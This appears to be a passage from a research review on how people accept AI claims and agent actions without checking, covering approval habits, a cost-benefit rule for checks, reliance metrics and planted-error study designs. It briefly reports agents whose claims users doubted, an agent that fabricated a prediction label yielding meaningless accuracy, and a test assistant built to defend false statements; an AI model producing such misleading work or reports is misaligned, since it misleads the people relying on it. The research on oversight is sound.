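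If quality did not fall, that may be because automated reviewers checked most of the code by the end and the AI tools improved during the study, rather than because the remaining human review was sufficient. The results do show that a large fall in human scrutiny doesn't quickly lead to a visible fall in quality. They don't show how many faulty changes people approved.

### From approving to believing

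Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be much more careful about its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or connecting to an outside service, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, which is not a reliable difference.

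Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, such as passwords left in the code they wrote, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve.

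People reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. The survey also did not measure how many requests people received. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but they leave this for others to test.

The survey shows more clearly that people can approve work without believing it's right. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, were somewhat more likely to agree. Those who agreed may have approved code despite having doubts about it.

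In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Someone with such doubts can still approve the next command, perhaps because the agent is working in an isolated environment or any damage would be easy to undo.

Approvals from Anthropic's testers are even weaker evidence of belief. A tester who clicked "approve" without reading the command formed no belief about that command. At most, the tester had a general expectation that the agent's requests were safe. The Spinozan model concerns what happens when people understand a statement, so an experiment in which many testers may not have read the commands can't support or refute it.

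Approving a pull request can show more about whether a reviewer believes the agent, because the agent often describes what it has done. A reviewer who reads "all tests pass" and approves without running the tests has probably accepted that claim. But the same approval could come from someone who ran the tests or skipped the description. He and colleagues counted all three cases as approvals without comment if the reviewer wrote nothing.

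## When is accepting without checking a mistake, and which measures show it?

Accepting a claim without checking it is a mistake only if a check would have been worth the effort. Many AI claims are so likely to be right, or matter so little, that a careful person would accept them unchecked. The reviewers who approved more code without comment when their company doubled its output may therefore have been right to do so. Most of the usual measures can't distinguish this from carelessness, because they record whether people followed the AI but not how much effort a check would have taken or what it would have prevented.

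### What a check is worth

Suppose a developer can either use an assistant's claim at once or check it first. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, d the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss if she uses a false claim, and C the cost of the check. Without a check, she loses p × L on average. With a check, she pays C every time and still loses L whenever the claim is false and the check misses it, which averages C + p × (1 − d) × L. The second total is smaller when:

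p × d × L > C

If 1% of a given type of claim is false, a check would catch 80% of the false ones, and a missed error would mean 500 minutes of rework, then checking a claim saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 500, or 4 minutes. Any check that takes less than four minutes is therefore worthwhile. If only 0.1% of the claims are false, the limit drops to 24 seconds, which leaves little time to consult the documentation.

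By this standard, whether a check is worth making depends on what she could have known beforehand, not on how the claim turned out. She makes no mistake by skipping a four-minute check on a claim with a 0.1% chance of being false, even if it turns out to be false. If the chance is 5%, skipping the check is uncritical acceptance even if the claim turns out to be true.

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, at least roughly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a right answer matters a lot, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. But people can weigh the two sensibly and still misjudge how likely the AI is to be wrong. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions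 in a row had little reason to expect that 12 of the next 40 would be wrong.

The value of d matters just as much. Hardly anybody can recognise a fabricated hotel review, so looking at one more closely barely helps, however serious the consequences. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if people can't detect any pattern in an AI's errors, their best policy is to always follow it if it is more accurate than they are and never follow it if it is less accurate.

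Distraction can also lower d, the chance that a check catches an error. If two other agents are competing for the developer's attention and her chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 40%, a check that was worth four minutes is now worth only two. This gives her more reason to skip the check, even though the claim is no safer. It is often more sensible to check later, when she can concentrate.

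The rule also assumes that she never rejects a true claim after checking it. If she does so 2% of the time and loses an hour each time, she loses about 1.2 minutes per check and should spend at most 2.8 minutes on it. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this problem among 233 people who checked complex factual claims with an AI's help. Some had to verify each part of a claim separately, which helped when the AI's advice was misleading. But it did not improve results overall, and people who gave the parts little thought could become too reluctant to follow good advice. Adding a prompt to reflect on the supporting documents made results worse, probably because it demanded too much mental effort.

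### How a long queue raises the cost

Suppose the developer has an hour to review 40 claims, and each takes four minutes to check. Twenty of the claims have a 5% chance of being false, so checking one saves 20 minutes of rework on average. The other 20 have a 2% chance, so checking one saves eight minutes. With unlimited time she should check all 40. In an hour she can check only 15, and all of them should come from the riskier group. If she checks a safer claim instead, she gives up the 20 minutes of rework she would have saved, on average, by checking a riskier one. The queue in effect raises C from four minutes to 20, so she is right to accept the safer claims unchecked.

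That is a good defence of someone who can't shorten the queue, but a developer who starts another agent is choosing to lengthen it. Suppose the extra agent saves her 40 minutes of work and makes five claims. Each claim has a 2% chance of being false, and she loses 500 minutes if she accepts a false one. If she checks none of them, she loses an average of 50 minutes, which leaves her ten minutes worse off overall. If she checks them all, she spends 20 minutes checking and loses an average of ten more to errors she misses, which leaves her ten minutes better off. The agent is worth starting only if she will have time to check its work.

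The same applies to an employer who doubles the output target without adding reviewers. Each reviewer may be making the best use of limited time, but the company still accepts claims it could and should have checked.

### Rare but severe errors

Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy data that takes 2,000 hours to restore. If a check again has an 80% chance of catching the error, it is worth spending up to 9.6 minutes on each check. That is more than twice the limit in the first example, although the error is 100 times rarer. Reading a command usually takes a few seconds, so it is well worth reading every command that carries this risk.

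Experience is a poor guide to such errors. After 300 correct answers in a row, a user might conclude that the assistant doesn't make mistakes, but an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time would produce such a run about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the user would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row. A run of 300 therefore justifies skipping checks when mistakes do little harm, but it is very weak evidence that skipping them is safe when a mistake would be ruinous. The rule is also too lenient for anyone who could not survive the loss, because it treats a tiny chance of disaster as no worse than a small, certain loss with the same average.

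Checking isn't worth the time when there is nothing to lose. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, but nothing of their own was at risk, so by this rule they may not have made a mistake. On their own projects, a dangerous command could destroy their work. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and five seconds of reading would catch 90% of the dangerous ones, reading is worth the time when the damage would exceed about an hour and a half of work.

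### Looking too rarely or just missing something

Moray and Inagaki made a similar argument about automation in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal operator will miss some failures. Missed failures alone therefore don't show complacency, though researchers had usually inferred it from them. If the best schedule allows one look at a gauge every 20 seconds, and a fault shows for only 10, an operator who follows that schedule will miss half of the faults. On this view, operators are complacent only if they look less often than the best schedule requires, so researchers have to work out that schedule before they can call anyone complacent. The flight-simulator experiments counted detected failures without working it out.

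*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate the best rate of checking. Its model measures how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. However, they became more efficient over time, and the paper argues that this is inconsistent with complacency having caused their poor performance.

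This is a fair challenge to the usual interpretation, but the operators' monitoring was still inefficient, and a high cost alone doesn't show whether they looked too rarely or at the wrong moments. The model also implies that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This is surprising, because a lower p normally justifies fewer checks, and the result presumably depends on the costs the researchers assigned. The best strategy would be even harder to calculate for AI assistants, because p varies between questions and nobody knows it exactly.

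### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms where half showed cancer, and 30% when the same mammograms were mixed into their ordinary work.

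Most of this seems to be a shift in response bias. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This change in threshold could explain the effect without any loss of sensitivity.

But some of the misses have other causes. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which is closer to skipping part of a check than to judging the evidence differently. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were slips by people used to pressing the same key. The same could easily happen with an "approve" button.

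A shift in the threshold can be the right response to rare errors. If R is the cost of rejecting a true claim and L the loss from accepting a false one, a reviewer keeps the total cost lowest by setting the threshold at:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × R/L] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a higher c means the reviewer accepts more readily. The table gives the best threshold for the rested reviewer in the earlier example, whose d′ is 2.1.

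| Share of claims that are false | Loss from accepting a false claim, compared with rejecting a true one | Best c | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 85% |
| 10% | Equal | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1% | Equal | 2.2 | 13% |
| 1% | 100 times as large | 0 | 85% |

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, and only 1% of claims are false, this reviewer does best by letting 87% of the false claims through. A stricter threshold would do more harm through needless rejections than it would prevent. But if accepting a false claim is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should be as strict as if half of the claims were false and the two mistakes were equally bad. The shift towards "nothing there" is probably a real mistake in cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal, but probably not when reviewing an assistant's suggestions about variable names.

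People can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but they overlooked tools in only 0.3% of all the pictures, compared with about 3.5% when tools were common. These experiments did not test written claims. If the effect carries over to them, people will catch a smaller share of an assistant's errors as it improves, but may still accept fewer errors overall.

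### Measuring reliance on 20 answers

Suppose a developer answers 20 yes-or-no questions about a program, such as whether a function is safe to call twice. She gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer and rates her confidence from 0 to 100. The AI is right 14 times and wrong six times.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
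| Right | Right | Right | 8 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 90 |

Researchers could describe her reliance on the AI in at least eight ways:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 16/20 = 80% |
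| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where her first answer differed from it | 6/10 = 60% |
| Follow rate on right answers | Right AI answers she adopted ÷ all right AI answers | 11/14 = 79% |
| Follow rate on wrong answers | Wrong AI answers she adopted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 5/6 = 83% |
| Relative AI reliance | Moves to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 3/6 = 50% |
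| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers she kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 1/4 = 25% |
| Confidence on wrong answers | Average confidence when she adopted a wrong AI answer | 81 |
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all answers | 12/20 = 60% |

The agreement rate is the least informative of these because it doesn't depend on whether the answers were right. Another developer might adopt all 14 right answers and only two of the wrong ones. Her agreement rate would also be 80%, but her accuracy would be 90%. The switch rate has the same weakness.

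Separate follow rates for right and wrong answers solve that problem but still exaggerate the AI's influence. The first developer adopted five wrong answers, but she had already chosen two of them herself. Schemmer and colleagues proposed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to exclude such cases. They argue that a mistake the AI caused differs ethically from one the person would have made anyway.

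The two relative measures are informative only as a pair. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on 200 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fabricated, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Without explanations from the AI, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. People therefore kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 70% of the cases where it was right, so they hardly distinguished wrong advice from right, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39% while relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69%, so people who saw the highlights did distinguish a little.

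Both relative measures also require participants to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for one. Outside experiments, people seldom write down their own answer before they consult an assistant, and on an unfamiliar subject they may not have one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may become anchored to their first answer, so asking for one may make participants rely on AI less than they normally do.

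Relative self-reliance is also harder to estimate when the assistant is usually right, because few cases count toward it. If the assistant is wrong in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the user's first answer was right in 12 of those 20 cases, the estimate is based on only 12 decisions and has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points either way.

### Accuracy and the right amount of reliance

Accuracy can be measured without recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice, and 16 of the 22 experiments reported it. But it depends on how good the AI is and how much people know, as well as how they use the advice. It can also stay the same when advice changes people's answers. The developer was right 60% of the time both before and after she saw the AI's answers, although the advice changed six of her answers, three for the better and three for the worse.

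Accuracy can also rise without an improvement in judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that an explanation or a warning may seem to work only because it leads people to follow more of the AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, and someone accepts a random half of its answers and rejects the rest. That person will be right 50% of the time. Accepting a random 90% would raise accuracy to 66%, although the person still couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

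Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

The developer disagreed with the AI ten times, and the AI was right in six of those cases. She took its answer six times, as often as someone who could always tell when it was right. But she ended up right in only four of the ten cases because she accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones, and telling her to trust the AI less would not address that problem.

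If nothing in the questions let her tell the cases apart, however, the ideal would be to accept all ten of the AI's answers and be right in six. By that standard she relied on the AI too little, even though she adopted five of its six wrong answers. Whether she overrelied in general therefore depends on what a check could have revealed, much as d determines whether a check is worthwhile.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that following the AI too often or too rarely accounted for only a small share of the lost performance. They measured losses in payoffs instead of counting errors, so choosing the AI's answer counted as a smaller mistake when it was nearly as likely to be right as the person's own answer than when it was much less likely.

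### Confidence, longer answers and missing checks

Measures based on answers don't show whether the developer believed what she adopted. Her confidence is some evidence of belief. It averaged 81 when she adopted a wrong AI answer and 82.5 when her final answer was right, so she apparently had little sense of which answers to doubt. But her confidence is only weak evidence of whether she should have checked, because high confidence is justified when an assistant is nearly always right.

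Many uses of AI don't produce answers that people can simply adopt or reject. For numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 60% tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like the agreement rate, this weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. For text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's wording survives into the user's final version. But this doesn't show whether the user caught the AI's errors, since a user may rewrite every sentence of a report and still keep its one false claim. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that a user can accept an assistant's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance.

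To identify uncritical acceptance, researchers would also need to know whether the person checked and what was at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions, because heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look fine. The stakes are harder to record. Suppose four of the five wrong answers the developer adopted concerned the wording of log messages, and one concerned how the program rounds customers' invoices. Her follow rate on wrong answers is 83% regardless of the topics, but the invoice claim may be the only one she was wrong to leave unchecked.

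## How can acceptance of false claims be tested in real work?

The most direct test is to plant a few known errors in AI output that people already review, then record whether they check each one, use it and later believe it. Records of clicks, edits and copying are cheaper and less intrusive, but researchers can't tell from them whether somebody accepted a false claim unless they know which claims were false. Laboratory experiments are a poor substitute because their error rates, stakes and tasks differ too much from those in ordinary work. A convincing test of distraction or volume would need several hundred people, which may be why such tests are hard to find.

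### Why laboratory rates don't transfer

When Shaw and Nave let people consult a chatbot about puzzles, those who did so followed about 80% of its wrong answers. That figure is a poor guide to how often an accountant or programmer accepts a wrong answer at work. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, mistakes had little or no consequence for the people making them, and the puzzles weren't part of anyone's job. People also had to rely on their own reasoning to check answers, without documentation or automated tests.

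These differences have opposite effects on how often people accept wrong answers. People who keep meeting errors have reason to be suspicious, so they may reject more wrong answers in a laboratory than they would from an assistant that is nearly always right. But they have less reason to make an effort when little is at stake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that a larger bonus for doing a task properly reduced overreliance, and adds that experiments with and without a bonus may reach different results. Nobody knows how large each effect is in a given job, so no simple correction can convert a laboratory acceptance rate into a workplace one.

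The participants and the AI are often unrealistic too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About seven imitated an AI instead of using a real one.

A long series of similar decisions might also make people careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people, who each read 50 short biographies and chose the subject's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some people did all 50 in one session, while the others received one block at a time, at least an hour apart.

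In general, people agreed with the AI more as the series went on, whether it was right or wrong, and spent less time on each biography. Among people who did everything in one session and saw no explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% to 60% in the fitted trends, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. In the same trends, d′ barely changed, from about 0.8 to 0.9, while c rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. These people seem to have become more willing to accept the AI's predictions without becoming worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

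Breaks should have helped if tiring sessions were the cause, but the results were unclear. Among people who had breaks, overreliance rose when the AI explained its predictions and fell slightly when it didn't. Each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so one person's answer could move a group's rate for a block by about eight percentage points. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have been restful.

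*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) later cited this experiment as showing that overreliance grows even when people use an AI in brief sessions over a longer period. But overreliance grew in only one of the two groups that had breaks. The experiment leaves open whether long sessions exaggerate overreliance or people come to trust any AI that is usually right.

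### Planting errors step by step

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly add mistakes to AI advice and see whether staff notice. It compares this to the fake scam emails that many companies send their employees. The paper does not report a trial, and a few additions would make such a drill a fairer measure of acceptance. Suppose a software company wants to test its support staff, who answer customers' questions with an assistant that summarises the product's documentation.

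The company should start with mistakes that the assistant really makes. Its experts could check several hundred past answers and find, for instance, that the assistant sometimes gives a setting's value from an older version of the product. Hunter and colleagues suggest the easier method of instructing the model to give a false answer and make it as convincing as possible. But errors made this way may be more persuasive than natural ones, so staff would seem more gullible than they are. Crude invented errors would have the opposite problem. Ghosh and colleagues aimed for something in between by planting errors that an AI could plausibly make through misreading a request or reasoning incompletely.

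Researchers can sometimes test acceptance without planting an error, because the AI predictably makes one itself. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left. In trial runs, the agent had made up a label for who left, based on other measurements in the data, and then predicted that label from the same measurements, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. This error appeared in 11 of the 20 finished notebooks, or 11 of the 15 that contained a trained model. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work.

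This method avoids deceiving anyone, and the task came from a real hiring assessment. But job applicants had several days to complete it, and many of the 20 participants weren't data scientists, so the result mixes the effects of time pressure and limited expertise. A newer model also might not make the error, and the test would then need a new task.

Staff should be able to detect each planted error with the tools they have. If they can't, accepting it doesn't show how carefully they work. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The company could give each error to a few experienced colleagues with plenty of time, and drop the errors that most of them miss. The colleagues' success rate also gives an estimate of d, the chance that a check reveals the error.

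Including errors of different severity helps show why someone accepted a false claim. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI systems whose design would also work for people. The researchers made subtle, clear and blatant versions of four types of error, spread them over three copies of each scientific paper, and left a fourth copy unchanged to check for false alarms. A person who misses a blatant error probably didn't read the passage, but someone who misses a subtle one may just know little about the subject.

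Planted errors should also be rare. Staff who find three in a morning will start looking for more and be more careful than usual. Perhaps one error in every 20 claims is a workable compromise for a short study, and far fewer would be better for a drill that runs all year. The drawback is that each person provides little data.

Before planting false claims, the company has to make sure that none can reach a customer. The software could hold every reply that contains a planted claim and restore the correct version once the employee has decided what to do, much as Anthropic's planted command never ran. Even then, an employee may remember the claim and repeat it on the telephone. Hunter and colleagues recommend against running drills during emergencies and suggest letting some staff suspend the drills. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

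Staff should consent to the assistant giving them some answers with deliberate mistakes over the coming months, but not be told when. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the study will probably underestimate how often they normally accept errors. A comparison between busy and less busy staff can still be fair if everyone receives the same notice, unless only the less busy staff have time to act on it.

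Afterwards, the company should tell each person exactly which claims were false and what the correct information is. The experiment with suicide notes suggests that a general announcement might not be enough. Hunter and colleagues also want organisations to watch for anxiety, excessive distrust of good advice, and staff who switch to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills.

Passing only people who report every mistake, and flagging anyone who misses one as potentially over-reliant, is too harsh when the test contains few errors. An employee who catches 80% of errors has only a 41% chance of catching all four in a four-error test. Someone who rejects everything the assistant writes would pass but be useless as a reviewer. The company should therefore also count rejections of true claims, and use the results to change workloads or tools, not to judge individuals.

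### A full design for load and volume

A larger study could use the same method to test whether distraction and volume cause people to accept more false claims. Suppose 580 support workers from several companies review an assistant's claims about their companies' products for an hour a day over one working week. They mark each claim "use", "reject" or "unsure", and a colleague deals with those marked "unsure".

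Half the workers review 16 claims a day and the other half review 48. Within each half, some workers get their claims from one AI session, and the others get them from three sessions that run side by side and sometimes interrupt with questions. One claim in 20 is false, so over the week a worker sees either four false claims among 80 or 12 among 240.

| Feature of the study | Rival explanation it addresses |
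|---|---|
| Chance decides who gets one session or three, and few claims or many | Careless people may choose to run more sessions or take on more work |
| The claims are the same with one session or three | Agents that run in parallel may produce harder or worse claims |
| Each claim has a true and a false version, and chance decides who sees which | The false claims may concern more obscure subjects |
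| Every group sees true and false claims | People may reject fewer claims of every kind, without getting worse at telling them apart |
| The share of false claims is the same at both volumes | People may miss more errors because errors are rarer |
| Everyone works for the same time | People with more claims may be more tired from longer hours |
| Errors appear at random positions, and everyone gets a full set of claims | Only people who click through quickly may reach the late errors |
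| People can answer "unsure" | People may guess "true" because they have to answer |
| The software records which pages people open | People may check a claim but miss the error |
| A later test includes claims that people never saw | People may use a claim without believing it, or may have believed it already |

Each feature fills a gap in an earlier study, such as the lack of a real "unsure" option in the Hopi experiment. Researchers should also report unfinished claims separately, which was not done in the experiment with timed puzzles.

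If workers with three sessions reject fewer false claims than the other group, the record of opened pages would help explain why. If they open the documentation less often but catch errors just as often when they do, they are probably accepting some claims without checking them. If they open it just as often but catch fewer errors, distraction has probably made their checks worse. This comparison is only suggestive, because workers choose which claims to look up.

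The later test, given a week after the reviews, measures belief separately from use. Workers judge a mixture of claims as "true", "false" or "don't know", and say whether they learned each one from the assistant, the documentation, a colleague or earlier experience. If 30% believe the false claims they reviewed and 10% believe similar false claims they never saw, seeing the claims probably raised belief by about 20 percentage points.

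Some workers may reject a claim but later call it true, perhaps because they remember the claim but not the correction. Others may use a claim but later answer "don't know", which suggests that they never firmly believed it, though they may have forgotten it. Asking workers where they learned a claim would also identify those who wrongly remember reading an assistant's claim in the documentation, and so have little reason to doubt it later.

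Waiting a week to test people and correct the errors leaves them with false information, so the delay is acceptable only for harmless claims. For riskier claims, the researchers would have to do both on the same day.

Workers with 48 claims an hour have 75 seconds for each, compared with 3 minutes 45 seconds for workers with 16. In practice, higher volume often means more work in the same hours. But if workers with more claims miss a larger share of the errors, the study would not show whether the cause is the shorter time per claim or the greater number of claims. An extra group with 48 claims and three hours a day could help separate the two, although its members would also work longer and might be more tired.

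### How many people would it take?

The number of people depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose workers with one session reject 20% of false claims, about the rate among unpaid participants in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, and workers with three sessions reject 14%. If each worker sees one planted error, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

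With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.14, the study needs about 611 people per group. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

More errors per person reduce this number, but not in proportion, because somebody who misses one error is likely to miss others. If each person sees m errors and the correlation between a person's responses to them is r, the number changes to:

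n × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

| Errors per person | People per group, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 611 |
| 2 | 397 |
| 4 | 290 |
| 8 | 237 |
| 12 | 219 |

Showing each person four errors instead of one reduces the sample needed by more than 300 people per group, but going from four to 12 reduces it by only about 70 more. The study would need at least about 183 people per group however many errors each person saw. Adding errors would also require adding claims to keep the errors rare.

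Both comparisons, one session with three and low volume with high, can use the same 580 workers, because each splits them into two groups of 290. But the study would be too small to show whether high volume does more harm when people also have three sessions. To detect a six-point difference between the effect of volume with one session and its effect with three, it would need about four times as many people.

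A study needs fewer people if everyone works under both conditions, with one session in one week and three in another, because each person serves as their own comparison. With four planted errors in each condition and the same correlation, about 107 people in all would be enough if load affects everyone to a similar degree. However, someone who discovers a planted error in the first week may be suspicious in the second. Randomizing the order of the conditions would balance this effect between them but wouldn't remove it.

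A single company may not have enough staff for such a test. If it split 50 people into two groups and showed each person four errors, it could reliably detect only a very large drop in the share of errors caught, from 20% to about 3%. A study that small might find no difference even if distraction did considerable harm.

### What clicks and edits can show

Companies that can't plant errors can still observe how people use AI output, most simply by measuring how often they open its sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages where Google showed an AI-written summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether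 after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The gap in ordinary clicks remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and type of the search and for differences between people. But the study was observational, and some searches may need no further reading if the summary answers them. The researchers also collected the search pages in April, after the browsing, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the analysis. The 1% figure counts only clicks on up to three cited links, so it leaves out checks made by opening an ordinary result or searching again.

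People don't seem to open many sources even when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. For every system, the students clicked or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students clicked about 12% of the references and hovered over about 22%. The study was small and preliminary, and students who already knew why leaves change colour had little reason to open a source.

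By contrast, many of the 1,503 US adults surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) said they check AI output. The two findings are compatible because someone who checks one important answer a month can truthfully say that they check, and comparing an answer with another website wouldn't count as a click on its sources. Surveys are therefore a poor way to estimate how often people check, and source clicks probably give too low a figure.

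Better records would help. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that saves the text of AI summaries along with people's searches and actions on the page. Researchers can then see what a person could have read without clicking anything, but not whether the person noticed an error.

Conversation transcripts also miss many of the checks people make. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI to classify 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may make people less critical. The difference could also arise because users can test a program by running it, without mentioning the test in the conversation, or because factual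 accuracy may matter less for the design of an app than for a research question.

Edits show that somebody worked on a text, but not that they corrected its errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers hospitals where AI drafts replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Researchers often measure the amount of editing with edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg takes one deletion, whereas a friendlier greeting may take 30 changes. A reviewer could therefore change much of a draft and still miss the wrong dose.

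*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) examines how similar a person's text is to the AI's, partly because earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions. High similarity shows that the AI influenced the text, but not that the person accepted its claims uncritically, because they may have checked every sentence before copying it.

Time on the page is even harder to interpret. An expert may spot an error in two seconds, while a distracted reader may leave the page open during a phone call. A longer time also does not show that someone is under more mental load. Slower responses to a vibrating motor are a more direct measure of that.

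These records would be more useful if researchers calibrated them with planted errors. Suppose staff catch 60% of errors when they look up the claim in the documentation and 10% when they don't. If the share of claims they look up then fell from 40% to 20%, we would expect them to catch 20% of errors instead of 30%. The company could then track lookups without planting more errors. This works only if looking up claims leads people to the errors. If people look up only the claims they already suspect, making them look up more might achieve little.

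### Patterns in mouse movements and copying

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to link such records to accepted errors. The 77 participants, recruited through two universities, ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each attempt. The assistant, based on GPT-4, gave a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false statements about the trip, and it defended these errors when people questioned them.

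For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final text. For the ranking, it was how much worse people did with the assistant than without it. Liu and colleagues also logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. They cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 were consistent enough to keep and 18 had particularly high or low overreliance. They identified five patterns.

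| Behaviour | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting five or six times a minute, with no editing | Trip | High |
| Reading the task carefully at the start | Summary and trip | Low |
| Returning to the assistant for each item | Ranking | High |
| Scrolling quickly, then copying or pasting long passages | Summary | High |
| Pausing, then writing a follow-up question to the assistant | Ranking | High |

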